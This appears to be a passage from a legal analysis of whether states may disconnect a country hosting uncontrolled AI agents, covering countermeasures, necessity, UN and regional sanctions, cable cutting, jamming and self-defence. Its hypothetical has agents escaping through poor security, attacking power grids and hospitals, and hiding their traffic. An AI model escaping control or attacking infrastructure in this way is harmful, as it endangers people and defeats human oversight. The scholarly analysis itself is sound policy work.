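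Other states could take countermeasures only if the host state had first broken an obligation. Its breach would be failing to stop the agents, under the *Corfu Channel* duty not to knowingly let others use its territory against other states. It would not be responsible for everything the agents did, because software outside anyone's control does not act on a government's behalf. The *Corfu Channel* duty gives little basis for countermeasures if the government did not know where the agents were, or if the agents had stayed on computers they were allowed to use.

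A government that takes countermeasures also bears the risk of being wrong about the facts. If the attacks actually came from a third country and only passed through the host state, the countermeasure would be unlawful, even if the mistake was honest.

Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must call on the other state to comply. It must also announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, unless the case is urgent. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, allow the state taking them to resume its obligations later. Switching off equipment meets this last requirement much better than destroying it. Countermeasures cannot involve force, violate fundamental human rights or override the inviolability of diplomats and embassies.

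Countermeasures excuse a breach only towards the state that committed the original wrong. If the isolating states jammed a satellite that served both the host state and its neighbours, the neighbours could still complain about harmful interference under Article 45 of the ITU Constitution.

Governments disagree about whether an unharmed state could take countermeasures to help a state the agents had harmed. The 2001 articles preserve the right of other states to take "lawful measures" when a breach affects a collective interest, but do not settle whether those include countermeasures. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that states could take countermeasures to help a victim of cyber operations. France rejected collective countermeasures the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice to support them.

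Supporters of collective action against a host state can point to 2022, when governments that Russia had not invaded froze its central bank reserves. But that example supports them only weakly, because the ban on aggression is owed to every state, while the duty to stop software from harming a neighbour is more naturally owed to the neighbour. The dispute matters most for jamming and other acts that would be unlawful without a legal excuse. A government that the agents had not affected could still suspend its own service under Article 35.

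### The plea of necessity

Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, even if the host state has committed no breach. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed that obligation or of the international community.

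The Commission favours examples of limited action against a physical danger. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground outside British waters and began leaking oil. After salvage attempts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when Hungary argued that it had abandoned a dam project on the Danube to avoid ecological damage. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found the peril too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

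Dropping traffic from one data centre might pass this test if the agents there were about to disable a power grid and the victims had no time to repair their systems. Isolating the whole country would probably fail because it would stop the host state's own banks and hospitals from working normally, which would seriously impair an essential interest. The isolating states would also have to prove that no narrower block could work.

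A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. If an American company had built the agents and let them escape through poor security that regulators had tolerated, the host state could argue that the United States had contributed. The contribution has to be substantial, so the developer's nationality alone would not be enough. Even if the plea succeeded, the isolating state might still owe compensation for the losses it caused.

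### The General Assembly

Under its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, the General Assembly can immediately take up an apparent threat to the peace and recommend collective measures if a veto keeps the Council from acting. It can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request by nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council* classes the Council's vote to call such a session as procedural, so a permanent member cannot veto it. In February 2022 the Council called a session on Ukraine even though Russia voted against it.

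The Assembly could therefore debate isolation quickly and recommend it by two thirds of the members present and voting, but it could not require states to carry it out. Articles 10 and 11 of the Charter give the Assembly the power to make recommendations on such questions, and the duty in Article 25 to carry out decisions applies only to the Council's decisions.

Two early recommendations show the difference. In December 1946 the Assembly recommended that members recall their ambassadors from Madrid and keep Franco's Spain out of the UN's specialised agencies. Some governments kept or sent ambassadors anyway, and the Assembly withdrew both parts of that recommendation in 1950. In November 1962 it asked members to break diplomatic relations with South Africa, boycott its goods, close their ports to its ships and refuse its aircraft landing rights. The resolution passed by 67 votes to 16, with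 23 abstentions. Britain and the United States, two of South Africa's most important trading partners, voted against it and continued to trade with South Africa.

Neither resolution recommended cutting post or telephone service, but the Charter would not have prevented the Assembly from doing so. The AI case would pose the same problem as South Africa did, because the governments controlling the most important links might be the ones that voted no.

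A recommendation would still help states that were willing to act, by showing that isolation had support beyond a few Western governments. It could also call on every member to use Article 35 at the same time and with the same exemptions. It would not override the ITU treaties, GATS or a neighbour's transit agreement, and a carrier could not treat it as a legal order. A government that wanted to go beyond its existing rights would still have to justify doing so as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity.

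### The Rio Treaty and the dispute over Article 53

Some regional bodies can bind their members. The 1947 Rio Treaty, a defence pact among American states, comes closest to Article 41 of the Charter. Its Article 8 allows the members' foreign ministers to adopt measures including the partial or complete interruption of "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and radiotelephonic or radiotelegraphic communications". They can act on any situation that might endanger the peace of America, by a two-thirds vote with no veto. Their decisions bind every party, except that no state has to use armed force without its consent. If the host state were in the Americas, the ministers could require many of its neighbours to disconnect it, though Mexico and several other countries have left the treaty.

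The legal doubt comes from Article 53 of the Charter, which bars regional bodies from taking "enforcement action" without the Council's authorisation. If that phrase includes cutting communications, a permanent member could also block a regional body from cutting off a state by vetoing the authorisation.

The Council argued about this in September 1960. The Organization of American States (OAS) had imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic for aggression against Venezuela, including a break in diplomatic relations. The Soviet Union supported the sanctions, but asked the Council to approve them under Article 53. Approval would have implied that the OAS needed it. The *Repertoire* records how far the governments disagreed, both then and when similar measures against Cuba came up in 1962:

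| Government | Reading of "enforcement action" |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Includes the measures listed in Article 41, so the Council must approve them |
| Poland | Means sanctions short of military action, because only the Council may authorise force |
| Ceylon | Covers measures under both Article 41 and Article 42, though the text is hard to interpret |
| United Kingdom | Means force that no state could lawfully use without a Council resolution |
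| Ecuador | Unclear, and perhaps limited to acts that would otherwise break international law |
| Chile (1962) | Means armed force, because Article 45 uses similar words for air forces |

The United States added that any OAS member could have taken the same measures alone. France found the Soviet request contradictory, since authorisation has to come before an action and the OAS had already acted. The Council voted nine to none, with two abstentions, for a resolution that merely took note of the sanctions. The United States later treated this as a rejection of the Soviet view, while the Soviet Union claimed that taking note amounted to approval.

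In March 1962, after the OAS had excluded Cuba's government from its activities and restricted trade with Cuba, Cuba asked the Council to refer the question to the International Court of Justice. One paragraph of Cuba's draft asked whether "enforcement action" could include the measures in Article 41. The Council rejected that paragraph by seven votes to four, and then the rest of the draft. Ghana thought the continuing doubt was the best reason to ask the Court. Chile worried about letting the five permanent members use their vetoes in the affairs of regional organisations.

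The Soviet reading has some support in the Charter's text. Article 2(7) refers to "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII, and lawyers generally include Article 41 measures among them, so it is awkward to give nearly the same words a narrower meaning in Article 53. But later practice favours the opposing reading. The Arab League imposed sanctions on Syria in 2011 and the West African bloc ECOWAS imposed them on Niger in 2023, both without the Council's authorisation.

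The British test works well for communications. Each American government may suspend service with the host state under Article 35 of the ITU Constitution, so a joint decision to do so would not permit anything that was previously unlawful. The test would not cover a regional decision to jam satellites or send ships to cut cables, because no member could normally do those things lawfully on its own.

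### EU sanctions

The European Union can also act without the Security Council. It banned the carrying of the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik five days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The ban needed no UN resolution, so Russia could not veto it. Unlike the organisations that turned down Ukraine's requests, the EU had the power to impose sanctions and to bind companies in its territory.

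The EU's General Court upheld the ban in 2022 partly because it was temporary and aimed at two outlets that had supported the invasion. A carrier or customer challenging a whole country's isolation could cite that judgment to argue that the EU had gone much further than the Court accepted. The EU could more easily defend a short block on named data centres.

The sanctions would need unanimous approval, so one member government with close ties to the host state could block them. Even if all 27 agreed, the regulation would not bind carriers operating wholly outside the EU. Viewers used virtual private networks to get around the block on RT, and agents could hide their traffic in similar ways if links through other countries stayed open.

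### Cutting cables without a mandate

If a neighbour refused to switch off a cable, other governments might consider sending a ship to cut it. According to Davenport, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not explicitly forbid states from deliberately damaging submarine cables. Its Article 113 requires every state to make it an offence for ships flying its flag, or people under its jurisdiction, to break a cable under the high seas wilfully or through culpable negligence. The United States is not a party to the convention.

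Cutting a cable could still be unlawful despite this gap, because other states have the right to lay and use cables on the high seas. A foreign warship that cut one in the host state's territorial sea would also violate that state's sovereignty. The isolating governments would therefore need an excuse for the damage, unless everyone concerned had consented. They would also have to show that the operation was not a use of force, because countermeasures can never excuse one.

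The International Law Association's *Submarine Cables and Pipelines Under International Law* (2024) sets out arguments for and against treating cable cutting as a use of force. On a narrow view, force means arms or military force with an explosive effect, so blowing up a cable counts but dragging an anchor across it may not. On a broader view, whether an act is force depends on its scale and effects, whatever tool is used. Breaking a cable damages property, which supports calling it force. But the main effect is an interruption of service, and a purely economic loss may not be enough. If patients died because a hospital went offline, lawyers could still dispute whether the deaths followed directly enough from the cut.

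Governments have been cautious about calling damage to undersea infrastructure a use of force. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and after a pipeline between Finland and Estonia was damaged the next year, states stressed the danger to infrastructure but did not publicly use the term for either incident. Opderbeck describes a series of broken cables in the Baltic and near Taiwan in which the ships' intentions were disputed. An announced operation to isolate a country would leave no such doubt about intent or responsibility. If a navy used explosives in the host state's waters, the case for calling it force would be strong. Cutting a cable on the high seas without hurting anyone might not count as force, but it could still be unlawful.

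### Whether the cut would be coercion

An act short of force can still be unlawful intervention. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice defined intervention as coercion over matters that a state has the right to decide freely. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore (NUS), applied this rule to cables at a September 2025 conference (described in NUS Centre for International Law, *International Law and the Protection of Submarine Cables and Pipelines*, 2025). His slides, *The Silent Treatment* (NUS Centre for International Law), distinguish coercion as extortion from coercion as control.

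Extortion consists of a demand and a threat, whether or not the state carries out the threat. White's example is the campaign by Saudi Arabia and its partners against Qatar. In June 2017 they expelled Qatari nationals and suspended flights, and later that month they demanded that Qatar break with Turkey and Iran and close the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Coercion as control does not require a demand and consists of taking away a government's ability to run its own affairs, for example by secretly changing the result of another country's online election.

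Under these tests, a threat to cut the host state's cables unless it shut down the agents could be extortion. Cutting the cables without warning could be control if the government could no longer run its hospitals, banks or police. Although each government had a right to stop service under Article 35, a joint suspension could still be coercive under White's first test if it came with an ultimatum.

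The opposing view relies on the other half of the Court's definition, which limits intervention to matters a state may decide freely. A government may choose its foreign policy or its television stations, but it has no right to let its territory serve as a base for attacks on others. On this view, pressing a government to stop such attacks is not intervention, because it is already obliged to stop them. The Court's treatment of the American embargo also suggests that withholding trade or services does not by itself amount to intervention. The Tallinn Manual distinguishes coercion from retribution and mere malice, so a cut meant only to contain the agents, with no effect on the government's choices, might also fall outside the rule.

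This view is persuasive for a suspension of service in response to attacks, but less so if the agents have harmed nobody abroad, because a government is then freer to decide what runs on its country's computers. It also does not make a naval operation lawful, because cutting the cable could still be a use of force or violate the rights of the cable's other users, even if it was not intervention.

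### Jamming and self-defence

Jamming from a state's own territory would be easier to excuse than cutting a cable. It normally destroys nothing, so it would seldom amount to a use of force. It would still breach Article 45 of the ITU Constitution if the satellite service followed the Radio Regulations. An injured state could defend the jamming as a countermeasure, provided it could confine the signal to the host state and keep emergency channels clear.

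A state that wanted to use force would have to rely on self-defence. Under Article 51 of the Charter, a state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs, without waiting for the Council, but it must report its action to the Council immediately. The International Law Association notes that court decisions reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, without fixing a threshold. A cyberattack that killed many people by shutting down hospitals might qualify, but stealing data or copying software would not.

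The harder problem is that no state would have launched the attack. The United States, Britain and others claim a right to use force against armed groups abroad when the territorial state is unwilling or unable to stop them, and they relied on it against Islamic State in Syria. Many governments reject that doctrine, and it has concerned organised groups of people, so applying it to agents that nobody controls would extend it further. The response would also have to be necessary and proportionate, so a state could not lawfully bomb a data centre or cut a cable if switching off its own connections would stop the attack.

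In an armed conflict between states, belligerents have more freedom to destroy cables. According to the Newport Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare, they may destroy cables between an enemy and a neutral state outside neutral territorial seas "if the necessities of war require" (quoted in Guilfoyle, 2025, *Rethinking the legal protection of submarine cables in armed conflict*). Under the older San Remo Manual, they are to avoid damaging cables that do not exclusively serve the belligerents. Governments could not gain these wartime rights merely by calling their response to rogue agents a war. If they started a war by attacking the host state, they would have to justify the attack under Article 51.
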